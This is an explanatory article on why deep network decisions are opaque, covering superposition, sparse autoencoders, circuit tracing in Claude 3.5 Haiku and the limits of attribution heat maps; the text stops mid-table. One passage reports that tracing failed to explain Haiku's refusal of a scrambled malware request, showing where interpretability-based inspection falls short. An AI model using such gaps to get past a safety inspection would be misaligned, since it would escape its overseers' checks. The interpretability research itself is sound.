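# Opaque decisions in deep neural networks, and the risk of using them before their failures and biases are understood

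## What it means to call a network's decision opaque

A deep neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the name of the thing in it. It calculates the output in many layers, each working on the results of the layer before, using adjustable numbers called weights, sometimes billions of them. A computer, not a person, sets the weights, adjusting them step by step until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. Deep networks diagnose diseases from X-ray images, predict the shapes of proteins and run chatbots, and many people base their beliefs on the results, as Beisbart observes in *Epistemology of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

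A decision is opaque when people cannot work out why a system made it, even with full access to the system. Deep neural networks often make accurate decisions, but those decisions are usually hard to explain. Because nobody wrote down the rule a network follows, its makers can put it to use before anyone knows which cases it gets wrong or which groups of people its errors affect.

### A classifier of chest X-rays

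A hospital might want software to flag pneumonia on chest X-rays. The creators of a traditional program fully determine its predictions, because they write the rules. In machine learning, as Beisbart and Räz (2022) explain in *Philosophy of science at sea*, the creators specify only how the program is to learn to predict. The usual method is supervised learning, which requires examples labeled with the correct answers. The hospital might use 100,000 old X-rays, each labeled 1 for pneumonia or 0 for no pneumonia.

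The network receives an X-ray as a grid of brightness values. An image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 50,176 numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, for instance one that replaces every negative number with zero. In symbols, layer *k* computes

hₖ = σ(Wₖhₖ₋₁ + bₖ),

where h₀ is the image, Wₖ and bₖ are the layer's weights and σ is the fixed function. The last layer produces a single score between 0 and 1, and the software raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold such as 0.5.

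Training is the search for good weights. It starts from random ones, which give useless scores. A formula, the loss, measures how far the scores lie from the labels on average. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and the computer moves all the weights a little way in that direction:

w ← w − η∇L(w),

where L is the loss and η the size of the step. The computer then repeats this a great many times. Nothing in the procedure mentions lungs. Any regularity in the images that helps to lower the loss can find its way into the weights, whether or not a radiologist would recognise it as a sign of disease. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts the point in a phrase common in the field, that networks are grown and not built, and draws the consequence that researchers typically do not know how their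 own models perform a task.

To find out whether the network has done more than memorise its examples, engineers set aside some of the X-rays before training, perhaps a tenth, and score the finished network on those. This held-out test is a fair test of new images that come from the same scanners as the training images, show the same mix of patients and carry labels from the same doctors. All of that may change when a second hospital installs the software. Such a difference between the training data and the data in use is called distribution shift.

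Networks trained on one collection of chest X-rays can perform much worse on another. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) trained several network designs on public collections and tested each network on its own collection and on the others. Every design performed strongly on its own collection and consistently poorly on the others. The size of the drop depended more on which two collections were paired than on the network design, so a better design would not have solved the problem. The networks mostly kept their sensitivity, the share of sick patients they flag, but lost specificity, the share of healthy patients they clear. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have pneumonia, if sensitivity holds and specificity falls from 90 to 70 per cent, the software catches as many cases as before but false alarms rise from 95 to 285.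 Testing the software on held-out X-rays from the hospital that supplied its training data would not have revealed this increase.

### Kinds of opacity

In an influential 2016 article, Jenna Burrell distinguished three obstacles to understanding a network's decisions. First, a company may keep its system secret. Second, the people who deal with the system may lack the expertise to read code. Third, machine learning calculates over a very large number of dimensions, which does not match reasoning on a human scale. A contract or a law can end secrecy, and teaching can supply expertise, but the mismatch remains even when an expert can see every weight. Philosophers of science have studied this third kind of opacity most.

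One starting point for defining opacity predates the current wave of deep networks. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) discusses simulations of physical and social systems. It calls a process "epistemically opaque" to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly the parts that bear on whether to accept the result. A process is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all of these elements. What counts as relevant varies. For example, one mathematician needs to see a step in a proof that another finds too trivial to write out.

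The weaker definition is broad. The February 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) notes that bookbinding is opaque to most people in this sense. The stronger definition is more interesting, because effort and study cannot remove an obstacle that lies in human nature. Boge and Paul Grünke add a further level, "fundamental" opacity, for processes whose relevant elements no one at all could know. Deep networks clearly meet Humphreys' standard if the relevant elements are the individual computations. Beisbart and Räz note that no human could follow in reasonable time either the computations of training or those that turn one input into an output.

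Whether the number of steps is really the problem is another matter, and here Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, parts ways with Humphreys. Even the simplest calculation on a modern computer runs too fast for anyone to follow, Creel points out, yet people can inspect it afterwards and understand it perfectly well. Conversely, someone who had stepped through every operation of a large program might still not see how the steps together produce the result. Creel therefore divides transparency by what a person knows:

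- *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rule by which the system turns inputs into outputs.
- *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries that algorithm out.
- *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened on one occasion, on particular hardware and with particular data.

Someone can understand a system's algorithm and code without knowing about faults in a particular run or in the data. For example, cosmic rays can flip bits in the detectors of a balloon-borne telescope, and finding those errors requires knowledge of the run. Studying the algorithm or code would also miss faults in the data used by software that predicts reoffending. The software relies on records of past arrests, in a country where the chance of arrest for the same crime differs by race.

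A deep network is unusual because the information people usually lack is available. Creel writes that someone with the weights and the input image could trace each artificial neuron's response through the layers and so predict the final classification, at least for a smaller network. They would still not know why the network classified the image correctly, or how much each neuron contributed. Only one of the two algorithms involved lacks functional transparency. Engineers wrote the training procedure and can state it in a line, as above, but nobody has stated the rule it produced for sorting the X-rays.

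Later work has refined the accounts of both the learned rule and the training that produces it. Humphreys moved away from counting steps, and *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes up his newer term, "representational opacity", which applies when no one can tell how a model represents the thing it makes predictions about. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) separates opacity of the finished function from "learning opacity", which concerns the process that led to it. Someone can know the update formula without knowing why training ended at one function rather than another. The paper traces this difficulty to features that networks in training share with complex systems in nature, including feedback and sensitivity to starting conditions.

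None of this amounts to a settled theory. Beisbart's encyclopedia entry, which appeared in October 2026, still treats opacity as a set of separate questions about what opacity and its opposites are, where opacity comes from, how valuable interpretability is, how to increase it, and how much of it to expect. Beisbart reports that computer scientists struggle with two different problems, explaining why a system gives a certain output for a given input and explaining why some models do so well on new data. A hospital that has received a surprising diagnosis from a system faces the first problem, while a hospital about to buy the software faces something closer to the second.

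### When a good record is not enough

The hospital might answer that it does not need reasons as long as the classifier is right. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek put forward a developed version of this answer in 2018, called computational reliabilism. They argue that people may trust the result of a computation if the process behind it yields mostly true results, and that people can establish this through tests, expert competence and sound research practice, without knowing the internals. This looks right in some cases, such as AlphaFold 2, a deep network that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. It has produced more than 200 million predictions, and comparisons with data indicate that a high fraction of them are very accurate. Beisbart thinks it fair to say that we are justified in believing the next one.

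A track record, though, supports trust only in cases like those on the record. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that models with impressive accuracy under training conditions can fail in spectacular or unexpected ways in real settings. The X-ray networks that did well in their original setting and badly elsewhere are an example. Ramón Alvarado, a critic discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on simulations, adds that opacity matters most to someone who is trying to learn how a thing fails. *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) argues that opacity in medicine can undermine efforts to make a model work beyond its original setting and can make joint decisions by clinician and machine worse. A reliabilist can accept all this and ask for tests at every new site. That seems reasonable, but it depends heavily on the choice of tests, and a tester who has no idea what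 the network responds to will find it hard to choose them well.

In the doctoral thesis *To err is human?*, Robert Geirhos (2022) of the University of Tübingen wrote that deep networks now often recognise objects as well as people do, but their complexity makes it very hard to understand how they reach a decision. The risk is that applications outpace understanding, so that people use machines without knowing when or why they will fail, be biased or succeed. The reasons for success matter because a hospital that does not know why its classifier works cannot tell whether it will still work with a new scanner.

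Geirhos's thesis compares the decisions of networks and people, whereas most earlier work compared their internal states, such as a network's activations and the firing patterns of neurons. Geirhos chose decisions because machine decisions affect people and "machine thoughts" do not. The patient whom the software wrongly clears goes home untreated whatever happened in the network's layers. The thesis borrows its methods from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that varies a stimulus in controlled ways and records what viewers report. One resulting measure is error consistency, which shows whether two decision makers err on the same cases more often than expected by chance.

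### Two routes to understanding

People can learn about a network by testing its behaviour or by examining its internal workings. Beisbart and Räz, following the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, make a similar distinction between methods that study how a trained model's outputs depend on its inputs and methods that aim to show how the model works. Sullivan argues in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models* that when scientists use a model to explain something and an error would have serious consequences, they need both stricter external validation and more transparency about the model's internal workings.

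Behavioural understanding means knowing, from controlled tests of a system's outputs, which inputs it gets right or wrong and which features of the input drive its decisions. The hospital could find where the classifier fails by running it on several hundred of its own X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and sorting the errors by scanner, age and sex. To learn more about why it fails, the hospital could change one feature of an X-ray at a time. For example, many X-rays carry a small letter that marks the patient's left or right side. If the pneumonia score falls when a technician covers the letter and leaves the lungs unchanged, the letter was driving the decision. The network then has a shortcut, which is a rule that worked on the training data and the held-out test but will not work everywhere. The hospital can run these tests without access to the weights, so even a secretive vendor could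 not prevent them.

The weakness of this method is that someone must suspect a letter on the X-ray affects the decision before they think to cover it. The number of possible X-rays is unlimited, and Creel argues that predicting a system's behaviour across unlimited inputs, and especially finding the source of unexpected behaviour, requires a model of the system and how it treats those inputs. Behavioural experiments can build part of such a model, one feature at a time, but they cannot show that the list of features is complete.

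Looking inside the network could do better on this point. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as aiming to explain how trained networks work by uncovering their mechanisms. A successful explanation of the classifier might identify a group of neurons that respond to the letter and raise the score for pneumonia, and it could do so before the software was used on any patient from a hospital with different letters. It could also distinguish between two networks that had given the same answers on every test so far. The hospital would still need testing to find out how many of its patients the fault would affect, since that depends on the patients and the scanners. Such an explanation also requires someone to translate millions of weights into a statement about letters and lungs, which the complete trace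 in Creel's example does not provide.

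## Why the learned rule cannot be read from the network's weights

A complete trace of the X-ray classifier's calculations does not show which numbers inside the network represent the letter or how later layers use them. A unit, or artificial neuron, in a trained network usually neither responds to just one recognisable thing nor has a fixed effect on the units after it. If every unit did both, finding the rule would be slow but simple, because an engineer could label the units one by one and read the rule off the weights between them.

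### Effects that depend on context

Suppose a unit computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), where *a* is 1 if the X-ray shows a letter and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if the image came from a portable scanner and 0 otherwise. On an image from a fixed scanner, the unit outputs 0 with or without the letter. On an image from a portable scanner, the letter raises the output from 0 to 1. The weight on *a* is 1 in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from that weight when the letter matters.

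Anyone can work this out for a single unit, but a layer of 1,000 such units has up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of units at zero and units above zero, each with a different set of effective weights. The next layer takes this layer's outputs as inputs and adds its own combinations. The engineer can say what a weight does for one image, or for a family of similar images, but rarely what it does in general.

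### More features than units

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents, such as the presence of a letter. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) admit that they have no fully satisfactory definition. They note that some units in image classifiers match features well, such as those that detect curves. Other units respond to a mixture of unrelated things, and units that cleanly match one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

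Elhage and colleagues use geometry to explain how a layer can hold more features than it has units, which they call superposition. A layer with two units outputs two numbers, which fix a point on a plane. A feature can correspond to any direction on that plane, including those between the two axes. Only two directions can be at right angles to each other, but the layer can hold a third feature if the directions overlap a little.

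Triangles are among the arrangements that their small networks learned, and a triangle is simple enough to calculate by hand. Let two units hold three features, a letter, a cloudy patch on the lung and a pacemaker, in directions 120 degrees apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−½, √3/2), w₃ = (−½, −√3/2).

If the features have strengths f₁, f₂ and f₃, the layer holds h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of that feature's direction with h (multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results), then replacing a negative result with zero. The dot product of each direction with itself is 1, and with either of the others it is −0.5.

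| Features present | Readings for letter, patch, pacemaker | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Letter and patch | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only the letter is present, the false readings are negative and the cut-off removes them. When the letter and the patch occur together, each halves the other's reading. When all three occur together, the readings cancel to zero. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the general pattern with an "interference matrix", a table of the dot products between every pair of directions. The off-diagonal entries, which are the −0.5s here, grow from small to substantial as a network packs in more extra features.

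Whether a third feature is worth this interference depends on how often features occur together. If each feature appears independently on 1 per cent of images, superposition gives an average total squared error of about 0.00015 per image across the three readings. Giving the letter and the patch one unit each and ignoring the pacemaker would give an error of 0.01, some 66 times as much. If each feature appears on half of the images, the error is 0.56 with superposition and 0.5 when the pacemaker is ignored. Training lowers the loss, so it should favour superposition for rare features and separate units for common ones.

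Elhage and colleagues observed such a change when they trained networks to represent five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, the network represented four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five as a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same kind of model but makes all features equally important. Directions also have to overlap in this version as soon as the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

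In the triangle, the first unit outputs f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃ and the second outputs (√3/2)(f₂ − f₃). The second unit's output rises with a cloudy patch, falls with a pacemaker and does not change with the letter, so neither unit responds to the pacemaker alone. Real layers can have thousands of units, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a single unit may help represent a great many features. Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their toy results apply to real networks. Superposition would explain the mixed responses of real units, but the toy models do not prove that it is the only cause.

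### Recovering the features

If features are directions, researchers can try to find the directions. Their usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first, meaning the outputs of its units. It works as follows:

1. Researchers run the original network on many inputs and record the activations h of one layer.
2. An encoder turns each h into a much longer list of numbers, a = max(0, Eh + c), where E and c are adjustable. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature.
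3. A decoder tries to rebuild the activations from the list, ĥ = Da. The columns of D are the directions of the candidate features.
4. Training adjusts E, c and D to minimise ‖h − ĥ‖² + λΣaᵢ. The first term penalises poor copies and the second penalises lists with much activity in them.
5. Researchers look at the inputs that activate each entry most strongly and give the entry a label.

The penalty on activity is necessary because the activations alone do not determine which features are present. The three directions of the triangle add up to zero, so a letter and a patch, each at strength 1, produce exactly the same h as a letter and a patch, each at strength 2, with a pacemaker at strength 1. The total activity is 2 in the first description and 5 in the second, and the penalty selects the smaller, which is a sensible guess if features are rare.

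The guess can also be wrong. When an image contains both a letter and a patch, h has length 1 and points midway between their two directions. If the autoencoder has room for a fourth entry pointing that way, it can represent the image with a total activity of 1 instead of 2. Training then favours a feature for "letter with patch", although the layer was built from three separate features.

A similar problem, called feature splitting, occurs in practice. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, wrote twelve prompts that the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during". They looked for a feature that was active on all twelve, as a true "say 'during'" feature would be, and found none. Individual features covered only some of the prompts, and they became narrower as the researchers enlarged the dictionary of candidates. A related fault is that general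 features can have gaps. For example, a feature for American cities may omit New York and Los Angeles because narrower features represent those cities instead.

### Tracing a decision through a language model

A list of features does not show how a network uses them. Ameisen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, developed circuit tracing to follow the features from a prompt to the model's next word. A circuit is a part of the network that carries out some task. Circuit tracing replaces the language model's layers that are like those of the X-ray classifier, but not the attention layers between them, which move information from one position in the text to another.

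The researchers first train a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, it learns a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, but it learns to reproduce what a layer computes rather than the layer's own activations. Each feature can also contribute to all later layers. The researchers then substitute the transcoder for the original layers, which gives them a replacement model made of features that people can try to label.

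To study one prompt, the researchers fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model and correct the transcoder's errors, so that the output matches the original exactly. With the attention patterns fixed, the contributions to a feature add up before its cut-off is applied, and each feature contributes its strength multiplied by a weight. The researchers draw these contributions as a graph, remove the weak ones and group similar features by hand. They then suppress or strengthen features in the original model to check whether the effects match the graph.

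The graphs showed some recognisable procedures. When an 18-layer model completed an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group", separate paths led from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for saying their first letters, and then to the answer "DAG". To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used several rough rules in parallel. Some features narrowed the answer to an approximate range, while another responded to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promoted answers ending in 5. In a companion study of nine behaviours in Haiku, other features suppressed the "can't answer" features when the question concerned a known name.

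Coverage was much less complete. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model produced the same next token (a word or piece of a word) as the original on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. The researchers had excluded easy cases by choosing prompts that the original model got right with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even when the two models produce the same token, the match does not show how the original produced it, because the replacement may compute it differently.

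The corrections also measure how much the transcoder misses. Its average normalised error was about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Haiku, even with 30 million features. In one example graph from the 18-layer model, 61 per cent of the influence on the answer traced back to the words of the prompt and the rest to error terms, which have no label and no known cause. A full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses another 20 per cent of the behaviour explained.

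The method failed on some prompts. Asked in a multiple-choice question when the Second World War ended, Haiku correctly chose option B, 1945. The graph showed that a feature marking the text after "(b)" led to the answer "B", but not how the model had recognised 1945 as correct, because that step ran through attention. Haiku also refused a scrambled request for malicious software, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. A safety inspector would particularly want to know why a model responds as it does to an unusual input like this, but the transcoder copies the model least accurately on inputs unlike its own training data.

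The tests on the original model gave mixed support. Across pairs of features, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of deleting the earlier feature. The original and the replacement responded fairly similarly one layer after a change, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. Some feature labels were also wrong. For addition, the researchers could check each feature against all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100, and they found that they had mislabelled some features when they relied on example texts alone. They expect the problem to be worse for something like refusal, because there is no complete list of cases to check.

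Later work has made the method more widely available and filled some of its gaps. In *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Anthropic released software for making the graphs on models with public weights, but still said that the graphs only "(partially)" reveal a model's steps. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations have replicated and extended the technique. Anthropic researchers have also begun to explain attention by dividing each attention score into contributions from pairs of features. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare this research to biology because the mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them. The comparison suits the present results, which are detailed accounts of particular behaviours that took considerable time and effort to produce. A hospital could use such an account to confirm a suspicion that its classifier relies on the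 letter on its X-rays, but not to certify that the classifier has no other shortcuts. Attribution methods, which score the parts of an input, and the reasoning that a language model writes out are easier to obtain but have their own problems.

### Several circuits for the same behaviour

Better transcoders would reduce the errors, but they would not ensure that there is a single correct circuit to find. To explain a mechanism, researchers have to identify both which part of the network produces the behaviour and what procedure that part carries out, and more than one answer to each can fit the same behaviour.

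Consider a small network that flags an X-ray when exactly one lung is cloudy. Let L and R be the cloudiness of the left and right lungs, from 0 for clear to 1 for fully cloudy. Four units compute

u₁ = max(0, L − R), u₂ = max(0, R − L), u₃ = max(0, L + R), u₄ = max(0, L + R − 1),

and the network raises a flag when u₁ + u₂ + u₃ − 2u₄ is above 0.5. An engineer tests it on the four combinations of clear and fully cloudy lungs and then looks for a circuit. The pair u₁ and u₂ gives all four correct decisions alone, by measuring the difference between the lungs. The pair u₃ and u₄ also gives all four, by checking that at least one lung is cloudy and then ruling out both. Deleting units does not help the engineer choose, since the network's decisions survive the removal of either pair.

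The choice of pair matters on new images. If both lungs are half cloudy, u₁ and u₂ are both 0, so an engineer who had chosen that pair would predict no flag. But u₃ is 1 and u₄ is 0, so the full network raises a flag.

A defender of mechanistic explanation can reasonably reply that the engineer should have tested half-cloudy lungs or demanded a circuit that reproduces the network's exact score. More tests would eliminate some candidates, but in a large network nobody knows which untested inputs would separate the rest. Requiring the exact score rules out both pairs here and leaves only the whole network, which is accurate but no simpler than what the engineer started with. Parallel routes also occur in real networks. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to one answer, so they did not require a mechanism to be strictly necessary before counting it as important.

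### The cost of searching for circuits

A network with 100 units has 2¹⁰⁰ possible subsets of units, about 10³⁰, which is too many to check. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) asked whether a cleverer method could avoid this search. They studied multilayer perceptrons, networks built from plain layers like those of the X-ray classifier, and defined a range of questions about their circuits, such as whether any circuit below a given size produces the same output as the whole network.

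They proved that many of these questions are NP-hard. If a method could always answer an NP-hard question in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems for which nobody knows one. Computer scientists believe that no such method exists, a conjecture written as P ≠ NP. Many of the questions stay hard even when the engineer considers only small circuits or accepts approximate answers.

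Results of this kind always depend on an unproved assumption, and one well-known assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, was refuted in October 2026. It held that 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a certain kind of logical formula can be true, requires time that grows as 2ᶜⁿ for some fixed c above zero, where n is the number of variables. OpenAI refuted it with an algorithm whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n, as Lance Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), discovered by an internal Claude model.

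The hardness results of Adolfi and colleagues generally rest on two other assumptions:

| Assumption | What it rules out for a hard circuit question | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| P ≠ NP | A method that is fast on every network | Open |
| FPT ≠ W[1] | A method that is fast on large networks whenever a chosen quantity, such as circuit size, is small | Open |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis | Not used | Refuted |

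The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the NP-hardness results, which assume only P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (3 December 2026) lists P versus NP as open and advises readers not to expect AI to settle it soon. The results for small circuits are a little less secure because they assume FPT ≠ W[1], a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. That claim would have followed from the Exponential Time Hypothesis and has now lost that support, but nobody has shown it to be false.

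The new algorithm gives engineers no practical help either. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster version amounts to exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer can store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the standard technique in existing programs for such formulas.

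Those programs also show why NP-hardness is less of an obstacle than it sounds. It concerns the worst case, and a method without guarantees may do well on the networks that people actually train, though it is hard to know when it has. A natural method removes one unit at a time and stops when any further removal would change the output. If two units cancel each other exactly, removing either one alone changes the output but removing both does not, so the search keeps both even though together they contribute nothing. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) proves that some circuit-search algorithms can miss a minimal circuit.

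Adolfi and colleagues also identified more modest questions that a computer can answer quickly. One is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output on one image and contains at least one unit it needs to do so. An engineer lists the units in any order and checks whether the first half of the list reproduces the output. If it does, the engineer tries a shorter stretch from the start of the list, and if not, a longer one. For a million units, about 20 checks are enough to find a stretch that reproduces the output but fails to without its last unit. This circuit may be far from the smallest, and a different order may lead to a different one.

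## Explanations of single decisions and how far they can be trusted

A radiologist who disagrees with an image classifier about one X-ray needs an explanation of only that decision, and software can produce one in seconds. For image classifiers, the explanation is usually an attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. A language model can instead write out its reasons in words. Both kinds of explanation can look convincing and be wrong, so researchers have devised experiments to check them.

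### What an attribution computes

The simplest attribution is the gradient. For each pixel j, it gives the rate at which the output S would change if the pixel became slightly brighter, written ∂S/∂xⱼ. Training uses the same calculus, but varies the weights instead of the pixels.

The gradient can be zero for a feature that matters. Suppose the classifier's score is S = min(1, 2p), where p is the density of a cloudy patch. The score reaches 1 when p is 0.5 and then stays level. On an image with p = 1, the gradient is 0, although removing the patch would lower the score from 1 to 0.

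Integrated gradients avoids this problem by comparing the image x with a baseline x̄, an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image. The method averages the gradient along the straight path from the baseline to the image and multiplies the average by the distance:

IGⱼ(x) = (xⱼ − x̄ⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xⱼ dα.

If the baseline has no patch, the gradient is 2 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average gradient is 1 and the distance is 1, so the patch's attribution is 1.

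The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's earnings among its members. For a network, the calculation starts from the baseline, switches the features one at a time to their values in the image, and records how much each switch changes the output. Each change depends on the order of the switches, so a feature's Shapley value is its average change over all orders. SHAP, a widely used method, approximates this value.

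Suppose the classifier's score depends on only two features, the letter on the X-ray and a cloudy patch. It gives 0.1 to an image with neither, 0.3 to one with only the letter, 0.4 to one with only the patch and 0.9 to one with both. An engineer wants to explain a score of 0.9 and takes an image with neither feature as the baseline. There are two orders, so the Shapley values are

letter: ½(0.3 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.4) = 0.35,
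patch: ½(0.4 − 0.1) + ½(0.9 − 0.3) = 0.45.

The attributions add up to 0.8, the difference between the image's score and the baseline's. A colleague might instead compare the image with a typical healthy X-ray that has the same letter, in which case the letter's attribution is zero. A third option is to average over a collection of healthy X-rays, half of which have letters.

| Baseline | Letter | Patch | Total |
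|---|---|---|---|
| No letter, no patch | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Letter, no patch | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Half of each | 0.175 | 0.525 | 0.7 |

All three calculations are correct, but they compare the image with different things. Covering the letter would lower the score from 0.9 to 0.4 and, with a threshold of 0.5, cancel the alarm, but someone who saw only the second row might conclude that the letter made no difference.

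### Heat maps from networks with random weights

Engineers usually display attributions for images as heat maps, which tempts people to judge them by eye. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a better check, based on the idea that a map showing what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. They replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another from the output backwards, and compared the maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels, and compared its maps with those of one trained on the correct labels.

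The gradient passed both tests, because its maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that involves no training. The method would therefore draw a similar outline of a bird for a network that had learned nothing, even though a crisp outline may persuade a viewer that the network looked at the bird.

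With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, partly because the method multiplies the gradient by the image. But the signs of the scores, which distinguish evidence for an answer from evidence against it, became scrambled almost immediately. The map therefore did depend on the weights, but a person looking at it could easily have missed the change.

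Later studies narrowed the conclusion. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) tried more methods, including a version of SHAP, and found that every method that leaves the gradients unaltered during backpropagation produced different maps when the weights were randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation also passed on specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails on one kind of image may therefore be usable on another. Passing does not show that a map is accurate, since a map can change with the weights and still misrepresent them.

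### Looking for a fault that nobody suspects

Attributions have exposed real faults. LIME, for example, fits a simple model to a network's outputs near one image. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues used it to show that a classifier identified wolves by the snow behind them. Examples like this suggest that a heat map could reveal to engineers that a network relies on the letter on an X-ray, even if they had never thought to test this by covering the letter.

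*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations can reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue. The researchers built this fault into networks on purpose. In one task, a network sorted X-rays of hands by bone age, and every training image from the pre-puberty group had a hospital tag pasted on it. In other versions, the cue was a set of stripes or a blurred background. The researchers then added the cue to images that lacked it. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85 per cent of its answers switched to the group linked with the cue, and as sound if fewer than 10 per cent switched for any of the cues.

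When an image contained the tag, the heat maps of faulty networks highlighted it. On the bone-age task, the maps from four attribution methods were compared with an ideal map that marked only the tag, and their similarity ranged from 0.65 to 0.81, where 1 means identical. But the maps of sound networks, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer who trusted the maps would have raised false alarms. None of the methods reliably showed when a network depended on the blurred background.

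An engineer who does not know about the tag may look only at images without it. On such images, three of the four methods gave maps that were only weakly similar between faulty and sound networks (0.35 to 0.39). But the engineer has only one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds for use. The scale ran from 1, "definitely not", to 5, "definitely". Some participants had received a warning about possible false cues. The median ratings of a faulty classifier were as follows:

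| Explanation shown | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Heat map (SmoothGrad, an averaged gradient) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat more hesitant about the faulty classifier, but only the group that received both a warning and TCAV scores clearly rejected it. TCAV measures how much a decision depends on a concept the user has defined, such as "stripes", so the user needs to have a suspicion before TCAV can confirm it. Adebayo and colleagues therefore recommend using these methods to check whether a model relies on a visible cue that the user already has in mind. For a heat map, the user should choose an image that contains the cue and compute the attribution for the answer the cue points to.

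*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) introduces a measure for comparing explanation methods of every type when the cue is unknown, and reaches the more hopeful conclusion that some of them may be effective. The engineer would still have to choose the right method without knowing what kind of fault the model has.

### A theorem about integrated gradients and SHAP

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for some questions, better engineering will not produce better heat maps. The theorem covers every attribution method that is both *complete* and *linear*, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output for the image and the average output for the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each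 feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

These properties remove information, though they sound desirable. If the output depends on a single feature, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x̄), whatever the function does between the two points. For example, three networks might each have a score that depends only on the brightness of the letter, and all three might give 0.1 at brightness 0 (the baseline) and 0.5 at brightness 0.6 (the image).

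| Network | Score as brightness increases | Attribution | Gradient at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rises steadily | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| B | Rises to 0.7 at brightness 0.4, then falls | 0.4 | −1 |
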